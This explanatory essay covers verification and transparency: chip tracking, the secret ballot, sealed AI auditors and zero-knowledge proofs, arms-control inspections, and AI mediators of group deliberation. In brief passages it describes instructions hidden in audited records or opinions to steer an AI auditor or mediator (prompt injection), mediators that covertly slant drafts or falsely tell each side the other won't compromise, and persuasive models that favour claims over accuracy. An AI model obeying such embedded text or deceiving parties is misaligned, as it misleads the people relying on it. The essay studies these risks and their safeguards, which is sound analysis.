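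On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, contained backdoors, citing American lawmakers' calls for chip tracking. Nvidia denied it, and said again in December that its chips have no kill switch, as reported in Business Standard's *Nvidia builds location-check tech to curb smuggling of restricted AI chips*. The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor, and China wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, which gave it another reason to cast doubt on the H20. Still, a denial was never likely to settle the matter, because it is very hard to prove that a chip with billions of transistors has no hidden function.

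Nvidia's location software, later called Fleet Intelligence, was optional when the company confirmed its existence that December. Nvidia said its servers could read data from the chips but not control them, and it planned to publish the code for outside researchers to examine. A year later, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use the software for Commerce Department audits, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

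CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026) reports that the software also records power use, temperature and system configuration. Data centre operators have good reasons to want these figures, but identifying which country a chip is in doesn't require them. Weeks of power readings might show when a customer started training a large model and how long the training took. Nvidia could avoid this problem by sending auditors only each chip's identity and approximate location.

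The Chip Security Act would make some form of monitoring compulsory. In March 2026, a House committee voted 42 to 0 for a version that did not require location tracking or remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). In early December, congressional leaders cleared the act for the final annual defence bill, though it had not yet become law. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

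The act would not let anyone switch off a smuggled chip. Representative Bill Foster, one of its sponsors, plans a stricter bill that would require every advanced chip to confirm that it had a valid licence before going online, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). This would stop smugglers more effectively than tracking alone, but it would also give whoever issues the licences something close to a kill switch, which Nvidia says its chips don't have.

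### Why voters may not prove how they voted

In all three disputes, the party being watched wanted to reveal less. Sometimes people also need to be unable to prove what they did, for their own protection.

Until 1872, British voters declared their choice in public, and a landlord could evict a tenant who voted against his wishes. Public voting also made bribery easy. Suppose a candidate would pay up to £50 for a vote, and a voter would sell for £20. If they agree on £35, each gains £15, but everyone else gets a worse election. If the voter can't prove how she voted, she can take the money and vote as she likes, so the candidate has no reason to pay. The secret ballot protects everyone else by making this kind of agreement impossible to verify.

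Secrecy has to be compulsory to work. If employees could choose to show their boss a photograph of their ballot, those who had voted as the boss wanted would do so, and everyone who refused would look disloyal. For this reason, several American states ban photographs of marked ballots.

In *Land and Power* (2008), Jean-Marie Baland and James Robinson studied Chile's introduction of an effective secret ballot in 1958. Before the reform, landowners could find out how their workers voted. Afterward, right-wing parties lost the extra support they had enjoyed in areas where many people worked on large estates. Other political changes may explain part of the shift, but we would expect this pattern if landowners had been controlling votes.

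Some laws protect workers in a similar way. Since 1988, US law has barred most private employers from even suggesting that an employee take a lie-detector test. Since February 2025, the European Union has banned AI systems that infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

AI could get around the secret ballot by guessing how people vote. A system that read employees' messages and recorded whom they had lunch with might estimate who would vote for a union. Someone could lose their job over the estimate even if it was wrong. To protect workers from this, the law would have to restrict what employers may infer as well as what they may record.

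If an AI assistant keeps a complete record of someone's day, an employer could invite staff to share their records to prove that they aren't looking for another job, and a refusal would look like a confession. A government could ask the same of citizens who want a permit or a benefit. But such records can also help the weaker side, for example when a delivery driver needs to prove that a parcel arrived or that her employer owes her overtime. A law could let workers use their own records in a dispute while forbidding employers to ask for them in any other situation.

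### Answering a question without showing the data

With structured transparency, an AI auditor in a sealed environment could tell the fishing companies whether either had broken the limit without showing them each other's footage. Cloud providers already rent out processors that encrypt data in memory so that the machine's operator can't read it. The companies would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and anyone with physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from such systems. That is a serious weakness if a state under inspection keeps the machine on its own territory.

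Both companies also need to know that the machine is running the auditor they approved. In a process called attestation, the chip signs a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded, and each company compares this with the fingerprint of the approved version. Only the people who approved the software need to see it. Apple has used attestation since 2024 to let iPhones check the servers that handle some of their AI requests. But a matching fingerprint doesn't show that the auditor is fair or hard to fool. For example, a company could hide an instruction in its logbook to make the AI system ignore the last ten pages.

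A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a physical version for checking nuclear warheads without exposing their design. Inspectors fire neutrons through a warhead, and detectors on the other side count those that reach them. Suppose a genuine warhead produces counts of 300, 700 and 450 at three detectors. The owner secretly preloads the detectors with 700, 300 and 550, so that each shows 1,000 after the test. The inspectors learn that the warhead is genuine but not what its counts were. If a fake lets 500 neutrons reach the first detector, that detector shows 1,200.

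The owner might try to load the detectors to match a fake. To prevent this, the owner prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which to use on the suspect warhead and which to use on a reference warhead. The inspector still has to trust that the reference warhead is genuine. Researchers have tested the method on metal cubes, but no arms control treaty uses it.

Zero-knowledge proofs already work well for simple statements, such as that a person is over 18. In the fishing example, a company could prove that its recorded landings total less than 100 tonnes without revealing any individual landing. The other company would still have to trust that the records were complete. Proving that a large AI model has done its work correctly is much slower. *zkLLM* (2024) needed up to 15 minutes to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion parameters, so proving the work of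 an AI auditor that reads millions of documents would be impractical.

Deletion is meant to prevent later misuse, but it is the hardest step to prove, because somebody may have made a copy first. If the data only left its owner in encrypted form, destroying the key makes every encrypted copy unreadable. This technique is common, but the parties must trust that nobody copied the key or the decrypted data. AI auditors have one advantage over people here, because an operator can wipe an AI auditor's memory, while a human evaluator embedded in an AI company can't forget the company's training plans.

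These methods can't protect a secret if the answers to a series of questions reveal it. Suppose a sealed auditor knew where Iran kept its enriched uranium and would answer only yes or no. An inspector could ask whether the uranium was in the northern half of the country, then in the eastern half of that area, and so on. Iran covers about 1.65 million square kilometres, and 20 such answers would narrow the search to about 1.6 square kilometres. The parties would therefore have to agree on the full list of questions before the auditor saw any data, and Iran would need a way to object to additions.

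## Does transparency help weaker or stronger states?

One side can gain more than the other from inspections even if inspectors ask only the agreed questions, nobody leaks the answers and no spies join the team. This is because an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns where its gates, guards and radars are.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this problem explains much of the world's arms spending. Rivals could save money by agreeing to build fewer weapons. Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain why they seldom agree, since a state could prove its compliance by opening its whole territory to inspectors. But that openness could also make the state easier to attack. Inspections must therefore be thorough enough to deter cheating, yet reveal so little else that the inspecting state would rather keep the deal than use what it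 has learned to attack.

In a simplified version of the model, a small state with 20 army bases promises a larger neighbour not to build missiles, in return for concessions worth 20. A secret missile programme at one of the bases would have a 10% chance of succeeding within a year. Success would be worth 60 and the attempt costs 1, so cheating is worth 0.1 × 60 − 1 = 5 before any punishment. The neighbour will hear about a success, because the small state gains by showing off its missiles. The neighbour detects an unfinished programme with probability τ. In either case it withdraws the concessions, so cheating isn't worthwhile if (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 20 ≥ 5, which requires a τ of at least 0.17. Inspectors can achieve that by visiting 4 of the 20 bases, chosen at random.

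Each visit also shows the neighbour how to attack that base. If the neighbour would rather attack than keep the deal once it has seen 8 bases, both sides would accept 4 to 7 visits. If AI then speeds up the engineering and doubles the chance of success to 20%, cheating is worth 11, τ must be at least 0.44, and inspectors need to visit 9 bases, so no number of visits satisfies both sides. They could still make a deal if the neighbour's satellites could detect the programme without visits, or if the visits revealed nothing useful for an attack.

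The history that Coe and Vaynman examine mostly fits. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited battleships without inspectors, because battleships took years to build and spies could see them in the shipyards. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspections, which Britain opposed. Its navy minister feared that visitors would discover the "bareness of the cupboard", and France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it. Iraq was far weaker, and American intelligence did exploit the inspections there. On captured tapes, Saddam Hussein and his officials discuss whether inspections would endanger the regime. Washington took their obstruction as a sign of weapons that no longer existed. Transparency can therefore threaten any state that has a weakness to hide, including a great power.

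In the early 1980s, the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union be free to inspect each other's missile sites anywhere and at any time, then decided it couldn't accept its own proposal. Later in the decade, American negotiators suggested placing a sensor at the exit of one factory to detect missiles of a banned type without revealing the design of the others. The two countries signed a treaty in 1987. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in the meantime, so the change of leader may explain the treaty just as well as the new inspection plan does. Vaynman argues in a later book that political change at home can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026).

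The arms races in the 2019 study account for almost 40% of military spending over the past two centuries, but we don't know how much less states would have spent if they could have allowed inspections without risking their security.

### Ten launchers or five hundred

A nuclear-armed state can deter an attack if enough of its weapons would survive to strike back. Suppose an attacker finds and destroys each of the state's N hidden launchers with probability p, independently of the others. The attacker destroys all of them with probability p^N, so at least one survives with probability 1 − p^N.

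| Chance of finding each launcher | 10 launchers | 50 launchers | 500 launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 65% | 99.5% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 10% | 39% | 99.3% |

A treaty that allows each side ten launchers can therefore protect them very unequally, even if both comply. If the stronger state can find 90% of the weaker one's launchers, and the weaker state can find only half of the stronger one's, the weaker state has a 65% chance of keeping at least one launcher after an attack, compared with 99.9% for the stronger state. Without the treaty, the weaker state might have built 50 launchers and been almost as safe as its rival. Inspectors who confirm that it has exactly ten put it in more danger, because an attacker who has located ten then knows there are no more to find.

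The calculation overstates the safety of large arsenals because launchers' chances of survival aren't independent. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* points out that Russia and China keep their launchers in garrisons in peacetime, so a surprise attack could catch many of them together. Likewise, if there is a 5% chance that an attacker has broken into the network that reports every launcher's position, even 500 launchers can't give a state more than a 95% chance of keeping one. A single surviving launcher may also not be enough. If missile defences could stop four missiles, a state with ten single-missile launchers would need at least five left to get one through. Its chance of keeping five is 62% if the attacker has a 50% chance of finding each launcher, and 0.2% if the attacker has a 90% chance.

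But an attacker has to estimate p for a war that nobody has fought, and it may lose several cities if the estimate is wrong.

### Better sensors and the weaker side

In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argue that p is rising. States have traditionally protected their nuclear weapons by putting them in concrete silos, hiding them or building a lot of them. More accurate missiles have made silos less safe. In 1985, the best warhead on an American land-based missile had a 54% chance of destroying a silo. By 2018 the figure was roughly 75%, according to their shorter article, *The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability*. Lieber and Press think better sensors have probably mattered even more. By their estimate, American satellites could photograph the roads around North Korea's missile bases at least every 90 minutes, and drones could watch the whole road network continuously.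 A missile truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour covers 60 kilometres in 90 minutes, so the satellites alone would leave it time to hide.

Lieber and Press expect the gap between strong and weak nuclear powers to widen. According to the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, they also expect countries that lag in this technology to resist further arms cuts, and the table shows that such countries have good reason to.

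The physicist Alvin Saperstein replied that Lieber and Press had shown no serious threat to missile submarines. *New Era or New Error?* (Snyder and Pelopidas 2019) made the same objection about American submarines. Carr and MacDonald of MIT objected that the article listed improvements in searching without comparing them with improvements in hiding. Lieber and Press answered that the United States had at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. They accepted that countermeasures work, but said that rich countries could afford better ones. The critics have a good case that the strongest arsenals are safe, but this offers little reassurance to North Korea, or perhaps to China, which keeps one of its six missile submarines on patrol. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* casts doubt on whether China's submarines could survive, because they are far noisier than American or Russian ones.

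von Hippel (2017), in *Comments on "The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability"*, warned that talk of disarming strikes is dangerous even if the strikes wouldn't work. In 1961, the Kennedy administration let Moscow know that satellites had shown how few long-range missiles the Soviet Union had. On the account that von Hippel follows, this drove Khrushchev to send shorter-range missiles to Cuba. A state that fears losing its weapons may also plan to launch them at the first warning, and warning systems have raised false alarms many times. So the stronger side can lose by seeing too well, or at least by saying so.

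AI adds to both sides of the argument. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military equipment by a factor of ten. A country with a large lead could then afford swarms of radar satellites to find launchers and underwater drones to follow submarines. His evidence includes the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and administration make up 49 to 70% of spending. Even if AI did all of that work for free, the other costs would have to fall by 68 to 80% to bring the total down to a tenth of the original. His case therefore depends on his argument that parts would get cheaper too, which is possible.

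Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, told the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2026 that submarines would probably stay hard to find. Very little except low-frequency sound travels far in seawater, and a navy can confuse a search by playing recordings of a submarine. An attacker would also have to find every submarine at once, since just one can carry as many as 200 warheads. He and his co-author Nikita Lalwani were less sure what would happen if AI improved very suddenly, which could leave the other side no time to respond. They think the outcome matters well beyond nuclear war, because fear of retaliation limits how far even a much richer state can impose its will on a nuclear-armed rival.

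### What inspectors and satellites give small states

Coe and Vaynman assume that inspections never improve the inspected state's military position. They reason that a state would reveal any secrets that helped it when revealed, even without an inspection. But others may not believe a weak state that vouches for itself. In March 2003, the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Security Council that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries. Iraq had already denied the purchase, but few believed it. The United States still invaded within two weeks of the agency's report.

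Most countries also can't afford spy satellites. The Open Skies Treaty, which NATO members and former Warsaw Pact countries signed in 1992, let its members photograph each other's territory from unarmed planes. The treaty limited how sharp the pictures could be. Officials of the observed country flew along, and any member could buy copies from any flight. So Portugal could have the same pictures of a Russian airfield as the United States, and could show them in public without exposing a secret source. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* counts the treaty among those that stabilised competition between East and West, though nobody has measured how much safer it made the smaller members. Those members couldn't stop the United States from leaving in 2020, when it accused Russia of restricting flights near Georgia and over Kaliningrad, or Russia from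 leaving a year later.

Commercial satellites now do some of the same work. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) used their images and other public sources to show that Russia's new long-range missiles and bombers are well behind schedule. The large increase in shorter-range nuclear weapons that American commanders predicted five years earlier hasn't happened either. The Estonian or Finnish government can use such findings to check Russian boasts and American warnings. Images can also show a strong state breaking the rules. Since 2023, the Philippine coast guard has published video of Chinese ships blocking its boats and firing water cannon at them, in waters where an international tribunal rejected China's claims. The videos have helped the Philippines win support from other countries, but they haven't made the Chinese ships leave.

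But access can depend on someone else's goodwill. In March 2025, while pressing Ukraine to negotiate, the US government suspended the country's access to commercial satellite images supplied through an American programme. Ukraine had some protection because a charity had bought its army the use of a Finnish company's radar satellite in 2022.

### Who can use the information?

AI should help small states most with interpreting images. Suppose a defence ministry has five analysts who can each study 100 images a day. If it receives 10,000 images, they need 20 days, by which time a missile brigade could be thousands of kilometres away. If software picks out the 200 images most likely to matter, they need less than half a day. The software will miss things, and an enemy who knows how it works can build decoys to fool it, but the ministry will have a list short enough to check.

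Shared institutions have provided small states with monitoring data and analysis without AI. The organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban uses about 300 stations to detect explosions, and it sends its members both raw data and analysed results. It aims to detect one-kiloton explosions at least 90% of the time, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025). That paper models a race between technologies for hiding a weapons programme and technologies for detecting one, and AI could speed up both. The model assumes, without measurement, that a programme has a 50% chance of being discovered when the two are evenly matched.

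Knowing about a threat is of limited use to a state that can do little about it. If the Philippines and the United States receive the same picture of a Chinese warship, only the United States can send an aircraft carrier. A weaker state can still move its launchers, call for help or publish what it has seen, and an early warning may save its forces. AI improves these options a little by saving time. But if Pimpale is right about military costs, AI will help much more if a state already has the factories and money to build weapons using that information.

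Powerful states can also arrange to be inspected less. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must accept inspections of their nuclear material, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their facilities to open. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of another, but the 1998 US law implementing it allows the president to refuse one on grounds of national security. AI could make powerful states more willing to accept inspections if a sealed AI auditor leaked less information than human inspectors do. It could also make them less willing if it improved their sensors enough that they no longer needed to inspect others in person. Coe and Vaynman expect better sensors to make more agreements possible, since a state that can check from orbit needs no visits. A state without such sensors still needs visits,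 but has less to offer in exchange because the other side no longer needs access to its sites.

Coe and Vaynman also suggest a neutral inspectorate that would report only whether a state had complied. Both sides would have to trust it to report breaches and keep secrets. If the auditor were an AI, the weaker side would have to trust a model too, and few countries can build the best ones. The weaker side could ask for an open-weight model and test its own copy for bias beforehand, but it would still need someone it trusts in the room when the auditor reads the real data.

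### Who designs the checks on AI?

No international AI agreement has an inspectorate yet, so there is no record of how much say weaker states would have in one. Congress is considering US-designed location checks for chips in other countries. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that rival powers monitor each other's AI projects and prepare to sabotage any that threaten them, and compares the monitoring to the Open Skies treaty. The comparison makes the proposal look better than it is, because Portugal could get what Open Skies promised without being able to attack what it photographed. Under the sabotage plan, a country that can't disable a data centre gains much less from monitoring one, while its rivals learn more about its own data centres.

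Smaller countries do have seats on some related bodies. The scientific panel on AI that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025 draws its 40 members from every region, but it reviews evidence and can't inspect anyone. Kenya and Singapore belong to a network of government AI institutes that has worked on common ways to test models. Neither body is responsible for designing inspections for a treaty.

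Earlier arms control suggests that small states can have more influence if they start the technical work before the great powers are ready to negotiate. In 1976, Sweden proposed an international group of scientists to work out how a seismic network could detect nuclear tests. The group tested its methods for years, and the 1996 test-ban treaty built on them. From 2007, Norway and Britain worked together on ways to check that a country had dismantled a nuclear warhead. In one exercise they swapped roles, with Norway playing the nuclear power, and British officials experienced being refused entry.

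Sweden already had good seismologists and its own seismic stations, but checking AI agreements may require cooperation from the few companies that design advanced chips and the few that train the largest models. Most countries can't insist on that cooperation. The Netherlands and South Korea are in a better position because the chip industry depends on Dutch machines and Korean memory.

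## How can persuasion be passed off as mediation?

A mediator's draft is harder for the parties to check than a sealed AI auditor's yes-or-no answer, which they may later find out was right or wrong. Many different drafts could fairly describe what the parties want, and each might lead to a different agreement, so whoever controls the mediator can pick the draft they like best.

Ten households live on a street where cars go too fast, and the council asks an AI mediator to find a solution. Three live beside the planned speed bumps and would accept only a speed camera. Four fear fines and would accept only the bumps. The other three would accept either.

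The mediator could write: "Everyone wants slower traffic, and seven of the ten households would accept speed bumps, though some worry about noise." It could also write: "Everyone wants slower traffic. The households beside the planned bumps fear for their sleep, and most of the street would accept a camera." Both summaries are accurate, but the first leads to a draft agreement on bumps, which seven households would support, and the second to one on a camera, which six would support. Whichever draft comes first will probably pass, and then nobody has much reason to ask for the other.

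The mediator also controls whom it consults and what it tells them in private. If it asks for opinions at an evening meeting, it will miss the nurse who works nights and sleeps beside the speed bumps. It could later tell her that seven households accept the bumps, without mentioning that six would accept a camera.

Human mediators can steer people too, sometimes just by what they ask. *Disputing neutrality when mediation empowerment is perceived as bias* describes a case in which Doreen wanted to end her relationship with Sheila, whom she accused of violence and illegal activities. The mediator mostly asked Sheila how the dispute had affected her and hurt the friendship, and reminded the two women that they were there to find something that satisfied them both.

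An AI mediator can steer people by accident as well as on purpose, and so far the evidence is mostly about accidents.

### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test of an AI mediator, which involved 5,734 people in Britain, usually in groups of five. The mediator was the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. He proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement.

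Each member privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines these predicted rankings like votes in an election. Members then rank the leading drafts themselves and criticise the winner, and the system writes new statements that take the criticism into account.

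Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators were ordinary participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat professionals. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

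The process also changed what people thought. If four members of a group agree with a proposal and one disagrees, the gap is 80% minus 20%, or 60 points. This gap grew by about eight points on average after mediation. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. The gap didn't change when people only read each other's opinions, with no mediator, so merely learning what the others thought can't explain the shift. In an exploratory analysis, the human mediators' statements had a similar effect when they won.

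To check how the machine treated minorities, Tessler and colleagues measured how close its statements were to each side's opinions. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their views had a weight of 29% in the first statements. The weight rose to 36% after the criticism round, but opinions still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

Tessler and colleagues also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. On five of nine questions, there was some evidence that people in different groups moved in the same direction. For example, support for making it easier to enter the country as an asylum seeker rose from 39% to 51%. They tested whether slanted statements could explain such shifts and found no significant link, though their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest one. They were also looking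 for accidental slant in a system they had built to be fair, not the deliberate slant that an owner who wanted a particular result would build in.

### Choices the participants never see

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) explains that participants in the Habermas Machine rank only a shortlist of four statements, and that the machine infers their preferences over the full set of drafts instead of asking them. If it writes 32 drafts, participants never see the other 28, including any that a second model wrongly predicted they would dislike.

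The rule for combining predicted preferences matters too. Three people might rate one draft 9, 9 and 2 out of ten, and another 6, 6 and 6. The first draft wins if the system adds up the scores, and the second wins if it looks only at the least satisfied person. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that an earlier version of the machine tried both kinds of rule. They see an explicit rule as an advantage because people can inspect and change it, for example to give a minority more say. But an owner can also change it, and the participants would see only a well-written statement.

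Some critics object to the aim itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises two such arguments. Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with the freedom to work out one's own position through discussion, and Palomo Hernández argues that a system's training data and targets already contain a view of what deliberation is for. Tessler and colleagues reply in the 2024 paper that people can endorse a statement because it records their disagreement fairly. This is a good answer if the statement does record their disagreement. On the street with the fast cars, a statement that people disagree about speed bumps would be honest but wouldn't reduce speeding.

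*Habermolt* (2026) goes further than the Habermas Machine by having AI representatives deliberate for people, because people have little time to read and respond to drafts. This would let far more people take part, but fewer would read the drafts closely enough to notice a slant.

### A facilitator that moved real money

Most mediators are likely to run on general-purpose models, which can be less fair to minorities. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 opinions on ten questions and had 18 models summarise them. The summaries tended to under-represent minority views and changed with the order of the opinions. This is consistent with the Habermas Machine's results, because Google DeepMind had trained that system for the task and tested it on small groups. A summary can also look right while leaving people out. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement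 via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) cites earlier work showing that systems may suppress minority views even when their summaries have similar meanings.

An experiment shows how steering can happen without anyone intending it. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked groups of three to divide a budget among three charities after a five-minute text chat. The groups' choices determined how $7,200 was donated, with more weight given to groups that agreed more. In the larger of two studies, 675 people took part in one round without a facilitator and two with different AI facilitators.

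The facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement, which was already high without them, but they changed where the money went. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less with one facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points less with the other. The larger drop is about a sixth of the average share in a three-way split. Transcripts suggest that the facilitators made unusual proposals seem more important by repeating them when summing up the discussion.

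Parisi and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis. With nine charities and two facilitators, there were 18 comparisons, and one could easily pass the usual 5% test by chance. But both of these results passed a much stricter 0.1% test, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The experiment doesn't show how far a deliberately biased mediator could go before people noticed.

Participants still preferred having a facilitator, and many praised the facilitators for including everyone, even though the amount each person contributed was no more equal than before. Satisfaction surveys would therefore be a poor way to detect a biased mediator. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) likewise recommends judging such systems by the quality of the deliberation rather than by user satisfaction.

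Private messages can backfire as well. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with 96 people in South Korea, in which groups of three "seniors" and one "junior" made business decisions. Final decisions matched the seniors' preferences 80% of the time. In groups where an AI system passed on the junior's messages, the juniors took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), which describes the same design, says that only the junior knew about the private channel. The researchers meant to help the weaker member, but a company could use a hidden channel to favor the seniors.

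Participants can also manipulate a mediator. A shopkeeper on the street could add a line to his opinion telling the AI system to treat his view as everyone's. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) tested attacks of this kind, known as prompt injection, on ordinary language models that write consensus statements. A combination of defences, including a detector for suspicious text, made the models much harder to steer, though better detectors may lead to cleverer attacks. Someone could also add AI agents to the discussion as ordinary members. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) warns that a consensus influenced by such agents may look like one that people reached on their own.

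### How persuasive is AI when it tries?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested models that, unlike the mediators above, were trying to win an argument. The paper was first released in June 2026, and a revised version reports 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three studies, participants rated their agreement with a British policy on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI system that argued for it, without being told which, and then rated it again. The human persuaders, except for the randomly chosen laypeople, competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

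| Persuader | Change in agreement, compared with a chat on a neutral topic |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

In a fourth study, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

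The AI systems' main advantage was probably that they provided more information. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to roughly human length and speed, the systems did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people could barely tell which claims were false. The same group's larger 2025 study in *Science*, with nearly 77,000 participants, had found that methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

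AI mediators can also write much more than the people in the discussion. In Parisi and colleagues' smaller study, a Gemini facilitator wrote about 540 words per discussion, while the three people together wrote about 116. Limiting how much a mediator writes might therefore reduce its influence, though the persuasion experiments don't test this.

Studies of survey participants leave open whether a persuader would be more or less effective as a mediator. People expect a mediator to be neutral, so they may examine its claims less carefully than those of someone openly arguing for a policy. But a mediator needs the trust of parties who want different things, and would lose it by arguing too openly for one side. Companies and governments also have advisers, and much more at stake than survey participants do.

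When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is reassuring for public debate, where people have time to reconsider, but a mediator only needs the effect to last until people sign an agreement.

### A mediator who openly takes sides

The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued that a mediator with no preference between the sides, the obvious remedy for hidden bias, may have trouble being believed. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd 2002), a working paper published as an article the following year, models a mediator who tells one side how likely the other is to fight.

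The same logic applies to a pay dispute. A company can offer its workers a rise of 2% or 5%. The union will accept 5% but might strike over 2%. The mediator knows whether the chance of a strike over 2% is 10% or 60%. If the mediator cares only about avoiding a strike, it will recommend 5% in both cases. The company knows this, so it can't learn the chance of a strike from the advice.

Now suppose the mediator sympathises with the company and gains 3 if the workers settle for 2%. If the chance of a strike is 10%, recommending 2% is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 10 = 1.7 to the mediator, so it recommends 2%. If the chance is 60%, the same advice is worth 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 10 = −4.8, so it recommends 5%. The company can then believe a warning, because the mediator would have preferred not to give it. But if the mediator gains 20 from a low settlement, it will recommend 2% even when a strike is likely.

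| What the mediator gains if 2% is accepted | Advice when a strike is unlikely | Advice when a strike is likely | Can the company learn from it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Offer 5% | Offer 5% | No |
| 3 | Offer 2% | Offer 5% | Yes |
| 20 | Offer 2% | Offer 2% | No |

Kydd illustrates the argument with two wars. In 1982, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig sent an envoy to warn Argentina's leader, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." Haig sympathised with Britain, so he had reason to give this warning whether or not it was true. In 1999, Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin persuaded Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milosevic, to accept a deal over Kosovo. Russia was friendly with Serbia, so Milosevic could believe a Russian warning that NATO might invade. But NATO had been bombing Serbia for more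 than two months, which may have been enough to persuade him.

An AI mediator trained to produce as many agreements as possible has the same problem as the mediator in the first row. It might falsely tell each side that the other won't compromise. Parties could trust it more if they could first test whether it makes false claims to get a deal.

A mediator's bias is less dangerous when a party knows which side it favours and can check its claims or get advice elsewhere. A buyer who knows that the mediator works for the seller can treat its "fair price" as an opening offer. But people often discount biased advice too little. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who earned more if the estimates were high. When the advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised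 did worse than those who hadn't been warned. Disclosure also helps little if the biased mediator writes the only draft.

### Which safeguards would catch a biased mediator?

Publishing a mediator's instructions would expose any order to favour one side. It wouldn't have revealed that the charity facilitators were moving money away from the Global Fund for Women, because nobody had instructed them to do that. A developer can also train a preference into a model without mentioning it in the instructions. Publishing the instructions is easy and worth doing, but it would mainly catch careless owners.

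Even when both sides choose the AI mediator, a large company could run thousands of trial negotiations on each candidate and agree only to the one that tends to favour it. A small supplier would see only a list of well-known names. To prevent this, both sides could share any test results before they choose.

Several mediators would have helped the ten households a great deal. If one had drafted an agreement on bumps and another an agreement on a camera, everyone would have seen that they had a choice. This works best with models from different developers, since copies of one model may all leave out the same option. Someone also has to choose among the drafts, and if the council does so in private, it takes over the mediator's power.

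An auditor can test an AI mediator for favouritism much as they would test an AI arbitrator, by rerunning a case with the parties swapped. In an invented dispute between a landlord and a tenant, each would make the other's arguments in the second run. If the mediator is neutral, each should win about half the time. An auditor would need nearly 800 runs, which software can do in a day, to have an 80% chance of detecting a mediator that favours landlords 55% of the time.

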